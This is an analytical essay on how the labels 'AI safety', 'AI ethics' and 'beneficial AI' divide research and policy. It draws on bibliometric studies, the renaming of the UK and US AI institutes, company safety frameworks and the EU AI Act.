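Suppose 100 people apply for jobs through a new hiring tool. Ninety of them gain 2 units each compared with the old process, because they get a quick answer and a more careful reading of their applications. The other ten, who are all the disabled applicants, lose 5 units each, because the tool counts career gaps caused by their illnesses against them and rejects them for jobs they could do. The total is 90 × 2 − 10 × 5, or +130, so the tool looks beneficial. The employer could instead buy a simpler tool that gives everyone a quick answer and ignores career gaps.

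| | New tool | Plainer tool |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 90 other applicants | +2 | +1 |
| Each of 10 disabled applicants | −5 | +1 |
| Total | +130 | +100 |
| Number of people better off | 90 | 100 |

Someone who judges by the total would choose the new tool as long as each disabled applicant lost less than 8 units. Someone who thinks a tool must not make a disadvantaged group worse off would choose the plainer one. As with the conflicting fairness requirements for COMPAS, arithmetic can clarify the choice but can't settle it. Judging by the total also assumes that a quick reply for one person can make up for a lost job for another.

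Russell acknowledges the problem in the BBC Science Focus article, where he imagines Robbie, a robot that serves everybody's preferences and so leaves its owner, Harriet, without dinner in order to help people in Somalia. He doubts that anyone would buy it. Hiring software raises the same problem. An employer pays for the tool, and the tool would learn from the employer's past decisions, so a machine built to achieve its user's objectives could reproduce the employer's prejudices. Russell has worked on versions of his theory that cover several people, but in *If We Succeed* he still lists how to weigh their interests as an open problem.

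Medical researchers faced this problem long ago. The Belmont Report made justice a separate principle from beneficence because a study can produce useful knowledge while one group bears the risks and another gets the benefits. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) give five moral arguments that technology should benefit everyone, based on human rights, beneficence, the accident of where people are born, the shared origins of knowledge, and global economic justice. This gives "beneficial" a definite meaning, but it depends on a good deal of ethical argument.

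### Ben Green on "social good"

Researchers who describe their work as "AI for social good" have faced the same question. Green (2018), in *Data Science as Political Action*, found that data scientists had no working definition of the phrase. He found none in the main dictionaries either, but Investopedia, a financial education website, describes social good as something that benefits the most people in the largest possible way. The hiring tool that harms ten disabled applicants might well meet that definition.

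The label had no definition, so it covered projects with opposite aims. Some researchers used data to hold the police to account, while others helped the police to classify crimes. Green's main example is a centre for AI in society at the University of Southern California. Its researchers introduced one project by discussing terrorist organisations such as ISIS, but the only paper they published from it classified gang crimes in Los Angeles. They relied on the police department's gang data, which Green calls notoriously biased. Many people in the affected neighbourhoods would not have called the result good.

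Green also compares the field to a greedy algorithm, a procedure that always takes the step with the best immediate result and so can miss a better final one. His example is bail. Many American defendants stay in jail before trial because they can't pay, and some reformers proposed replacing cash bail with software that predicts who will be arrested again or miss a court date. Other reformers wanted to end detention before trial. The software might be beneficial compared with cash bail and harmful compared with ending detention, so calling it beneficial means little without naming the alternative. The Pretrial Justice Institute, which had long supported such software, stopped supporting it in February 2020.

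A weakness of the comparison with algorithms is that a programmer can calculate the height of any hill, but nobody can calculate in advance how a society without pretrial detention would turn out. Small reforms are also easier to reverse if they go wrong. Green's point about naming the alternative still holds. His criticism doesn't favour the name "AI ethics" either, because he thinks ethics as data scientists practise it is just as vague, and he wants them to argue openly about politics.

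Green himself mentions one group, Mechanism Design for Social Good, that had stated a clear aim of improving access to opportunity for people who have had little of it. Berendt (2018), in *AI for the Common Good?!*, asks who defines the problem and what the side effects are. She proposes checking claims of benefit through "ethics pen-testing", named after the practice of attacking a computer system to find its weak points. NeurIPS's *Towards a Social Good?* describes a 2019 workshop at a leading AI conference, where the organisers asked a panel who defines social good.

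Despite these efforts, *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) repeats the complaint that the field lacks a definition. *Impact Matters!* (2026) reports that nobody has evaluated the real effects of many "AI for good" projects, and proposes a method for auditing them. An audit would show whether the hiring tool harmed disabled applicants, but only if the auditor thought to compare them with other applicants.

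### Who uses the phrase now?

Companies talk about benefit mainly when they discuss advanced AI. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", and Google DeepMind says it wants to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Neither statement includes a way to weigh a gain for most people against a loss for a few.

Some researchers now use "beneficial" to describe a model's character. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes training a model in "beneficial traits" across subjects from creative writing to business. One of these traits is truthfulness, which means keeping to the strongest claim the evidence supports. This training could reduce some near-term harms, such as false reassurance from a chatbot, but it doesn't affect whether a company had permission to use its training data.

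In policy, "beneficial AI" tends to mean useful applications. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) grades governments' policies partly on whether they offer incentives, such as grants, for "beneficial AI" that addresses societal needs. The work of a researcher who audits police software would not easily fit that meaning, because she is trying to stop a harm and may not produce an application.

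The Future of Life Institute itself has turned to other terms. It lists five open letters from 2023 to 2026 alongside the original letter and the Asilomar principles, and none of the five has "beneficial" in its title. One, from 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, and the latest is the *Pro-Human AI Declaration*.

There is little sign that people who work on near-term harms have adopted the name "beneficial AI". The closest case is *Model Cards Revisited* (2025), a study of the documents in which developers describe their models. It places fairness under "Beneficence", alongside benefits to society and the environment, but Beneficence is one principle in a framework for ethical AI. The study finds that the documents contain almost no information about fairness.

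## How do researchers use the terms?

Researchers have largely ignored "beneficial AI" as a name for work on near-term harms, but many more of them now write about AI safety. Several teams have counted the papers in AI safety and AI ethics and examined their topics. The counts suggest that researchers did not generally treat biased decisions as a safety problem, so Chace was asking for much more than a new label. However, the results depend heavily on how each team defined the two fields.

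### Safety overtakes ethics

In the most recent count, Silva and Oduro collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three cover language processing and three cover ethics and society. The ethics conferences published only 2.5% of the papers.

Silva and Oduro used a language model to sort every paper into one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. They defined ethics as research on the harms that AI causes to people and groups, such as discrimination, privacy loss and unaccountable decisions. They defined safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. The model kept borderline papers. A second model reread the ethics and safety papers and dropped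 those in which ethics or safety was only a side note, which left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

In 2020 the conferences accepted 34 safety papers, 0.5% of the total. In 2025 they accepted 1,282, or 6.4%. The number of ethics papers grew about as fast as the conferences did, staying between 5% and 7% of the total. Safety overtook ethics in 2025, when the conferences accepted 1,213 ethics papers. About two-thirds of the ethics papers appeared at the machine learning and language conferences, so ethics researchers had not withdrawn to their own meetings.

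Only 246 safety abstracts, or 11%, mention any harm that AI does to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. The safety figure hardly changed while the field grew more than thirtyfold. For evidence, almost 94% of safety papers rely on automated measurements, such as benchmark scores, while about 1% study people, 0.8% draw on systems in use and 0.4% audit a system. Among ethics papers, about 10% study people, about 5% draw on systems in use and about 5% audit a system. An investigation like the one that exposed the health-risk score would be rare among the safety papers.

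The 11% figure shows how rarely safety researchers say who gets hurt, not that they are indifferent. Silva and Oduro did not count abstracts that mentioned only "harmful content" or catastrophic risk, so a paper on how to stop a chatbot from explaining bomb-making might not count, even though its purpose is to keep people alive. The share varies by topic, from 2% of papers on interpretability, which examine what happens inside a model, to 22% of papers on red-teaming and 46% of the few papers on auditing. Interpretability is the largest topic in the field, so it lowers the average.

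Silva and Oduro looked most closely at race, because they argue that safety requires addressing racism against Black people. Of the 254 papers they found that deal with race in some depth, 245 describe the racial harm in the vocabulary of ethics, three use the vocabulary of safety or of both fields, and six use neither.

Some of the 245 are about safety measures. Researchers found that filters for toxic language, and the training that makes chatbots harmless, can work against speakers of African American English. Chace would presumably call such a filter badly designed, and this fault fits his argument very well, but the researchers who found it wrote about it as an ethical problem.

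### What the definition builds in

Silva and Oduro acknowledge that part of their result comes from their definitions. Under their rules, a paper on social bias in a language model belongs to ethics unless its authors treat the bias mainly as a safety problem of the most advanced models. They chose this narrow meaning of safety because AI companies use it when deciding which risks require action. Their class totals are therefore not proof that researchers think of bias as ethics.

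They offer three measures that they say do not depend on the classes: how often safety papers engage with race at all, which vocabulary each abstract uses for racial harm, and where the papers on race appear.

The first measure isn't really independent. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities, but under the definition of safety, much of the work on race already belonged to the other class. The measure of vocabulary is better because the model assessed each abstract's wording separately from its class, though it received the class with the abstract, which may have influenced it. The measure of place is the most reliable because a paper's conference doesn't depend on how safety is defined. The three small ethics conferences published 139 of the 254 papers on race, or 55%. The four machine learning conferences, which publish most safety research,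 published 30 in total.

To check whether a language model can sort papers reliably, Silva and Oduro had a model from a different developer repeat samples of the work. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper, and 85% of the time on whether an abstract mentions harm to people. They also agreed 85% of the time on whether the concern was central enough for the paper to count, but this is weaker evidence of reliability. The first model labelled 77% of the papers as central enough, and two models that each did so at random for 77% of papers would agree about 65% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.70 for harm and only 0.46 for centrality. The totals for each field are therefore less certain than the findings about harm and race. One of the two authors also judged 131 labels on which the models disagreed,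 and agreed with the study's original label on 73% of them.

Papers can get different labels when different researchers define the terms. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, counted work on robustness and explanation as safety. Silva and Oduro compared the labels of 4,317 papers that appear in both their collection and Roytburg and Miller's. Their model's labels matched 81% of the ethics labels but only 27% of the safety labels. It put 31% of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers under reliability, 32% under general machine learning and 10% under ethics. So "AI ethics", the name that Chace wanted to drop, has a more settled meaning than "AI safety", at least when language models apply the definitions.

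### Who writes with whom?

Roytburg and Miller wanted to know whether people in AI safety and AI ethics work together. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They linked authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with a single paper, which gave a network of 4,564 people.

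They report that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field. The two fields are similar in size, so about half would stay within one field if people chose their co-authors at random.

Roytburg and Miller present the 83.1% as collaboration between people who work exclusively on one side. They call someone a pure safety author if her papers match only safety keywords, and a pure ethics author if they match only ethics keywords. But by these definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author could never have written a paper together, because its keywords would count towards both of their records. Every collaboration across the divide must involve somebody with a mixed record, as 2,328 of the 4,564 authors have. The 83.1% probably measures how often people write with others who lean the same way, which is still good evidence of a divide, but not of complete separation.

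A single ordinary word in one abstract could be enough for a mixed classification, because the safety list includes "testing" and "validation" and the ethics list includes "transparency".

Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the fields depends on a few people. For each pair of a safety author and an ethics author, they found the shortest chain of co-authors that joins the two. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of these chains, and the best-connected 5% lay on 88.1%. The figures were nearly as high, at 52.9% and 86.4%, when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random across the same network. A few researchers have many co-authors, and almost any two groups in such a network would depend on them.

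The two fields are modestly separated in co-authorship. Within five co-authorship steps, 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author are connected, compared with 21.5% if the field labels were random. The figure is 23.6% for two safety authors and 15.0% for two ethics authors, so an ethics author is slightly less likely to be within five steps of another ethics author than of a safety author.

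Roytburg and Miller point out that co-authorship doesn't measure what people read. A researcher could learn a lot from the other field without writing a paper with anyone in it.

### How much safety research is about present systems?

Chace wanted to extend "AI safety" from future systems to present ones. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that the term already covers present systems. On 1 November 2023 they searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers connected with eleven influential works, read through about 2,800 results and kept 383.

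They then sorted the papers by the kind of risk each one addressed. The largest of the eight groups deals with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled data or corrupted images that make a classifier fail. The smallest deals with undesirable behaviour and includes the few papers on superintelligent systems that might escape human control. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) reports that about two-thirds of the 383 papers proposed or tested a concrete way to reduce a risk, and only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction.

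This supports the view of Chace and others who think the narrow meaning misdescribes the field. But the search made a wide answer likely, just as Silva and Oduro's definition made a narrow one likely. "Robust" is an everyday word in statistics, and someone who designed a classifier to cope with noisy data may never have thought of herself as an AI safety researcher. The review also left out most preprints, as well as the online forums where people argue about extinction, so it probably understates how much attention that subject gets.

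The review provides less evidence about near-term harms than one might expect. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded papers that apply only to one narrow use, which would rule out much research on a particular kind of hospital or police software. Research on present systems also need not be about present harms. For example, a researcher can measure the errors today's classifiers make on blurred photographs without studying whether those errors led to any arrests.

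Other writers deliberately use "AI safety" in its wide sense. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) describes three layers of AI safety, which are ethical safety, functional safety, and the effect of AI on the systems around it. Under that scheme, bias is a safety problem and needs no new label.

### Shared problems, different reasons

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh later compared the two fields directly in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), using 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers published up to July 2025. The ethics papers are everything published since 2018 at FAccT and AIES, the two main conferences on the subject. The safety papers are the 383 from the review and 1,397 more by selected individual researchers and organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Redwood Research. Unlike the other teams, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified each paper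 by its origin.

They compared the words in titles and abstracts. One of them then read all 3,550 in random order and assigned each paper up to three risk categories. The table shows some of the differences.

| | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctive words | Disparity, injustice, recourse, facial recognition | Catastrophic, bugs, out-of-distribution, backdoor |
| Risks that the other field hardly covers | People cannot contest an automated decision; companies collect data without consent; software manages workers | Outsiders tamper with the signals that reward an AI agent; AI agents collude with each other or improve themselves |
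| Typical remedies | Fairness measures, audits, design together with the people affected | Training against attacks, study of a model's internal circuits, monitoring of its written reasoning |

The left-hand column contains most of what Chace listed in 2019. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that safety researchers have done almost no work on understanding and reducing bias, and almost never involve the people affected.

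Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety both study seven categories of risk: opaque models, misjudgements of what a system should or can do, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, undisclosed sources of data, conditions that change after training, and malicious use. Their reasons often differ. Ethics researchers want explanations of a system's behaviour so that somebody can be held accountable for its failures, while safety researchers want explanations to prevent those failures. On governance, ethics researchers mostly ask who should be liable, and safety researchers ask how to keep a system reliable.

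One category that both fields use is close to the design-defect argument. Safety researchers write most often about systems that do harm because somebody specified or modelled the task wrongly, as happened with the health-risk score. People in both fields already have the idea that Chace wanted them to share, but they don't have a shared set of cases.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also looked for change over time. They used software that turns each title and abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and they compared the lists by cosine similarity:

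similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists. A value of 1 means that they point in the same direction, and 0 means that they have nothing in common. Over the years, safety papers came to resemble the average ethics paper more closely, but ethics papers did not move towards the average safety paper.

They warn that part of this drift may come from AI writing tools, which make all scientific prose more alike. Their choice of papers may also contribute. The earlier review stops in November 2023, so every later safety paper comes from the chosen organisations and individuals. Several of these, such as RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI, do a lot of work on policy, and policy papers read more like ethics papers than papers about noisy data do. The drift is therefore only weak evidence of convergence.

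### Separation and convergence at once

These studies seem to contradict each other, partly because they counted different things. Silva and Oduro describe two fields that focus on different harms, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe a narrowing gap.

| Study | What counts as AI safety | What counts as AI ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Silva and Oduro | Work on controlling, understanding or securing highly capable systems | Work on harm to people and groups |
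| Roytburg and Miller | Papers that match safety keywords and pass a language model's check, including work on robustness | Papers that match ethics keywords and pass the same check |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025 | Papers that mention AI with words like "safe", "robust" or "align" and aim at safe AI | Not counted separately |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026 | The 2025 papers and the output of chosen organisations and researchers | Everything at two conferences |

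A privacy paper by an Anthropic researcher could count as ethics in the first of these studies and as safety in the last. Silva and Oduro's rule keeps the two fields separate, while a rule based on a paper's origin lets them overlap.

The rest of the explanation is that the fields can study the same subject but look for different harms. In Silva and Oduro's own figures, more than half of the safety papers in 2020 were about understanding how models work. By 2025, 60% were about attacking, testing or constraining models, and most of the growth in this work followed the spread of chatbots. Safety researchers had moved towards products that hundreds of millions of people use. Over the same years, the share of safety abstracts that mention harm to people stayed at about 11%.

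For example, a safety researcher tests whether a toxic-language filter blocks abuse, and an ethics researcher tests whether it also blocks ordinary remarks in African American English. Software that compares the two abstracts will rate them as similar, because both discuss filters, toxicity and language models. Yet the researchers may never have met, and only the ethics researcher would notice that the filter was silencing speakers of African American English.

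### Would a new name change the work?

Many people already use "safety" for present systems, which is the most encouraging result for Chace. His reading of the word was not unusual in 2019 and isn't now. But researchers still mostly discuss the harms on his own list as ethics, which is the least encouraging result for him. Silva and Oduro found only one paper that both described racial harm in safety terms and named Black communities. The 2025 paper, by Juana Catalina Becerra Sandoval and Felicia Jing, appeared at an ethics conference. It draws on the history of community campaigns for road safety and does roughly what Chace recommended.

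None of these studies can show whether relabelling would change what researchers do, because they record the words and subjects that researchers chose for themselves. The choice of subject may well come first. For example, someone trained in law who cares about discrimination will publish where similar researchers do and pick up their vocabulary.

A change of name could make the figures misleading. If all the ethics papers in Silva and Oduro's collection had counted as safety papers, the share of safety abstracts that mention harm to people would have been 55% instead of 11%, even though the research was the same.

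Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe another way a shared name could leave the work unchanged, which they call compartmentalised coexistence. Two groups attend the same conferences and divide the labour, with one handling fairness and the other alignment. Nobody then asks how fairness and alignment affect each other, and a filter that passes the safety group's tests can keep failing the people the fairness group studies.

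Roytburg and Miller suggest benchmarks that require a model both to resist attempts to break its safeguards and to treat groups of people fairly, so that a developer could not improve one score by sacrificing the other. Researchers could adopt such benchmarks whichever term they use for their work.

Measuring the effect of the name alone would take an experiment. A funder could send reviewers the same proposal for research on biased hiring software, calling it safety research in half the copies and ethics research in the other half, and compare the scores. It could then follow the teams it funded for several years to see whether those funded for "safety" still interviewed rejected applicants or had switched to benchmarks.

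## What changed when governments and companies changed the words?

Nobody has run that experiment with funders, but since 2025 the British and American governments have renamed several bodies that had "AI safety" in their titles. The effects of these changes are harder to isolate than they would be in an experiment, because the new names came with new politicians, budgets and tasks. The order of events still helps separate the causes. If an institute dropped its work on bias before it changed its name, the new name can't have been the reason.

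| Old name | New name | Date | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | UK AI Security Institute | 14 February 2025 | To reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications |
| US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | 3 June 2025 | To stop limiting innovators while keeping AI secure by national standards |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | 9 December 2025 | To reflect long-term priorities and the pace of AI development |
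| AI Safety Institute Consortium (US) | NIST AI Consortium | 29 May 2026 | To reflect wider goals, including innovation and adoption |

### Vance in Paris

The first summit in the series, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, was called the "AI Safety Summit". By the 2025 meeting in Paris, the name was the "AI Action Summit". The US vice president, JD Vance, said there on 11 February that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU* highlighted his remark that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

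He said that American AI should remain the world's standard, that heavy regulation could kill the industry, that AI must stay free of "ideological bias" and censorship, and that AI should create jobs without replacing workers. He still wanted the internet to be safe, but he distinguished between stopping a predator from preying on a child and stopping an adult from reading an opinion the government thinks is misinformation.

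Andrew Ng responded to the speech that same week with his essay in favour of "responsible AI". He was thrilled that Vance had emphasised opportunity. Ng believed that the Bletchley summit had slowed European AI development without making anyone safer, because it focused on science-fiction fears. He disliked the word "safety" because it made people think of distant dangers, while Vance associated it with regulation and the policing of opinion.

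### The UK institute

The British government had at first used "safety" in its wide sense. *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* said the institute would examine "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four areas for early tests: abilities that criminals or hostile states could misuse, societal impacts, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Societal impacts included privacy harms, biased outputs and systemic discrimination, which make up most of Chace's list. The institute recruited Chris Summerfield, a neuroscience professor at Oxford, to lead its work on societal impacts.

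Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government that took office in 2024, announced the new name at a security conference in Munich three days after Vance's speech. His department wrote in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study how people could use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. But Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, he told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* (2025) that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on".

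The founding documents contradict him, since they list societal impacts as one of the four areas. He may still have been right about the emphasis, because a list of what a new body will "likely" test is weak evidence of how its staff later spent their time. The other three areas were all about security or control, and Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the institute from the start, also said it had always focused on security.

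In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) argued that the change matched what the public expected of such an institute. He said his department would deal with bias elsewhere, through general work on assurance and a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The government had launched that competition in 2023 with up to £400,000 for projects, compared with the £100 million it had given to the taskforce that became the institute.

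The new remit still included some near-term harms. The institute gained a team that works with the Home Office on crimes such as making images of child sexual abuse with AI, which people already do. The remit dropped harms that don't involve a criminal, such as hiring software that turns away disabled applicants or a false facial recognition match that leads police to the wrong woman. The word "security" suits this division because people mostly use it for protection against an attacker, while "safety" also covers accidents and bad design, so anyone who wanted to bring bias back into the institute's work would now have to argue against its name.

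The word does not explain why the government mentioned freedom of speech, which had never been one of the institute's main tasks. Vance had just complained about governments that police opinions, and Fortune (2025) reported that Britain, like the United States, had declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration. Ministers probably wanted to stay close to Washington and chose a word that fitted. The timing doesn't prove this, since a department probably needs more than three days to prepare a new name, a new team and an agreement with the AI company Anthropic, all of which Kyle announced together.

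The critics mostly objected to the change in remit, so keeping the old name would not have answered their main complaints. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, worried about the loss of attention to bias. UKTN (2025) reported that the fact-checking charity Full Fact found the change "disappointing" and accused the department of downgrading its standards.

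### The US institute

In the United States, the wording of the institute's working documents changed before its name did. President Trump replaced his predecessor's AI policy in January 2025 and called for systems free of "ideological bias". In February the government was preparing to cut staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the institute. A former senior official told Axios (2025) that being "allergic" to the word "safety" might not matter in the short term, and was more concerned that the government would lose sight of the most powerful models.

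In early March NIST sent a new agreement to the outside scientists in the institute's consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that advised it. According to the news site Biometric Update, NIST told them to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. The previous agreement had encouraged them to help find and fix discriminatory behaviour in models. The institute kept "Safety" in its title until June, so the political change to the objectives came about three months before the new name. The removal of "responsible AI", only weeks after Ng had recommended the term, suggests that choosing a milder name may not avoid trouble.

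Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name on 3 June. In *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that censorship and regulation had been presented as national security. The renamed center would make voluntary agreements with developers and test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also compare American systems with those of rival countries and resist foreign rules that the government considered burdensome. None of its listed tasks concerns discrimination or privacy.

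Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a shift of emphasis from safety to secure innovation, and found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory because he promised both to hold AI to national security standards and to stop those standards from limiting innovators. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an article from an advocacy group, MacKenzie presented the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Both views are reasonable. The government still meant to test powerful models for dangerous abilities, which could look like continuity to someone worried about biological weapons but not to someone worried about biased hiring software.

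The word "bias" stayed in use, but with a different meaning. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies not to buy AI from companies whose chatbots showed partisan bias, which the order identified with diversity programmes and critical race theory, among other things. Michigan Public (2025) quoted his promise that the government would deal only with AI that pursues "truth, fairness and strict impartiality". Brookings reported that, under the accompanying plan, NIST was to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. A developer might adjust a chatbot because it describes Black job applicants less favourably than white applicants with the same record. That reduces bias in the sense Chace used in 2019, but an official applying the 2025 order might think it adds bias.

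NIST renamed the consortium as well, in May 2026. One of its six task groups is titled "Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations". That group works on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, flawed reasoning and attacks on models, to make language models useful to intelligence analysts. Its description does not mention discrimination. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* pointed out that NIST had published no records of the consortium's earlier meetings or achievements, which makes it hard to tell how much work on fairness the consortium had done. NIST (2026) expected the consortium's activities to resume in earnest only in August.

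### The international network

In November 2024, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At the first meeting, in San Francisco, NIST described the network's purpose as advancing "the science of AI safety". The members also announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as AI-generated images and recordings, which people were already using for fraud and sexual abuse.

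The members changed the name after a meeting in San Diego a year later. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says that the new name reflects the network's evolving priorities and that Britain will coordinate it. According to NIST, the San Diego talks covered good practice in automated tests of AI. The AI Security Institute says the network's work strengthens the science behind such tests.

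The new name refers to a method but not its purpose. A scientist can measure how often a model discriminates as easily as whether it helps to design a weapon, so the name neither includes nor rules out near-term harms. The public descriptions don't settle the question either, because they hardly mention particular harms.

Politics probably explains the network's name better than any scientific reason. By December 2025 the British and American members had dropped "safety", but Japan, South Korea, Canada and Singapore still had AI safety institutes, and all of them could accept "measurement". Members could also attach their own purposes to the word. The British minister spoke of building trust, while the American centre wanted the network to promote innovation and counter authoritarian influence.

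### What companies promise

The companies that build the most capable models publish documents with names such as "frontier safety framework" or "responsible scaling policy". In these, a company describes a dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it. The company tests its new models and promises to strengthen safeguards or pause if one reaches the threshold.

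Silva and Oduro report that these frameworks cover much the same three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks and loss of control. Most contain no threshold for discrimination, so a company could discover that its model systematically disadvantages Black people who apply for housing or jobs and have no obligation under its framework to act. Silva and Oduro also object that companies wrote the frameworks internally, without consulting the people affected. They think the omission also affects research, because the frameworks determine which tests people build, and those tests influence which research gets funded.

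Part of the reason may be that thresholds measure what a model could enable someone to do, which usually grows as models improve, whereas even a very simple program can discriminate severely, as the health-risk score did. Companies can also deal with bias outside their frameworks, and several publish bias test results when they release a model. But a poor result does not oblige them to delay the release.

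Two frameworks are exceptions and do include discrimination. The chip maker NVIDIA covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an independent AI ethics committee to review it. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, covers harm from ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes. It has a commercial reason to do so, because companies like its customers lose discrimination cases.

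Cohere included discrimination in its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* in the same month that the British government removed bias from its institute's remit and added "security" to the institute's name. The words "secure" and "security" were compatible with both covering these harms and leaving them out.

Companies also have teams with these words in their names. In November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company laid off nearly all of its team for machine learning ethics, transparency and accountability. Microsoft laid off what remained of its ethics and society team in March 2023 but kept a separate Office of Responsible AI. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the staff to generative AI products.

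A handful of cases can't show that ethics teams are unusually vulnerable, or that one name protects a team better than another. In May 2024 OpenAI also dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future systems far more capable than people, less than a year after announcing it. These companies were also going through mass layoffs, rushing to build chatbots and losing senior staff.

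### Keeping both ideas

EU legislators used the vocabularies of safety and rights together in the AI Act of 2024. The law's stated purpose includes a high level of protection for "health, safety" and "fundamental rights", and the three appear together throughout the text. The fundamental rights include privacy and freedom from discrimination.

The phrase matters because the Act attaches a procedure to it. The Act classes software for hiring and judging creditworthiness, among other uses, as high-risk. Once the duties for such systems take effect, a provider will have to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, then reduce them by design as far as is technically feasible. An engineer who finds that her hiring tool rejects people because of career gaps caused by illness will have to treat that as she would treat a loose machine guard. This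 closely resembles the design-defect argument, except that the law supplies the requirement that Chace assumed.

The Act also bans some systems outright, including software that builds facial recognition databases by indiscriminately copying photographs from the internet, as Clearview AI did. This ban applies no matter how accurate the software is.

This approach has two weaknesses. First, the provider must judge whether the remaining risk is "acceptable", and for most high-risk uses it does so without an outside assessor. Engineers are used to accepting a small risk of injury, but it is less clear how much discrimination would be acceptable. Second, a broad phrase does not guarantee broad priorities. Under the Act, the makers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. An early draft included large-scale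 discrimination among the risks that every company had to assess. The final version names four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber-attacks and harmful manipulation. Each company has to consider for itself whether a risk to fundamental rights also qualifies, even though the law's definition covers such risks.

Researchers have also tried to combine the words. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose president is Stuart Russell, held its first conference in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025, shortly before Vance spoke there about AI opportunity. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite the association as an existing effort to bring the fields together. They don't assess its work, and their warning about people who share a conference but keep separate agendas would apply to it. Counting how many of its papers have authors from both fields would be a better test of whether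 it brings them together than looking at its name.

### When only the word changes

In the cases above, governments changed names and tasks at about the same time. In late September 2026, however, Trump signed an order that changed almost nothing except the term, requiring federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. The order's reason, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), is that the new term better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, the term covers exactly the technologies in the existing legal definition of AI, although the order asks officials to work on a new definition. NIST's 2017 web page about its AI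 work is now titled *Super intelligence*.

Researchers already used "superintelligence" for something far more advanced. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts find the government's term more aspirational than accurate. The government may now use "super intelligence" in official papers for a program that checks benefit claims for fraud. Staff already hesitate to overrule such programs, as officials who heard appeals in Idaho did, and the new name might make them hesitate more.

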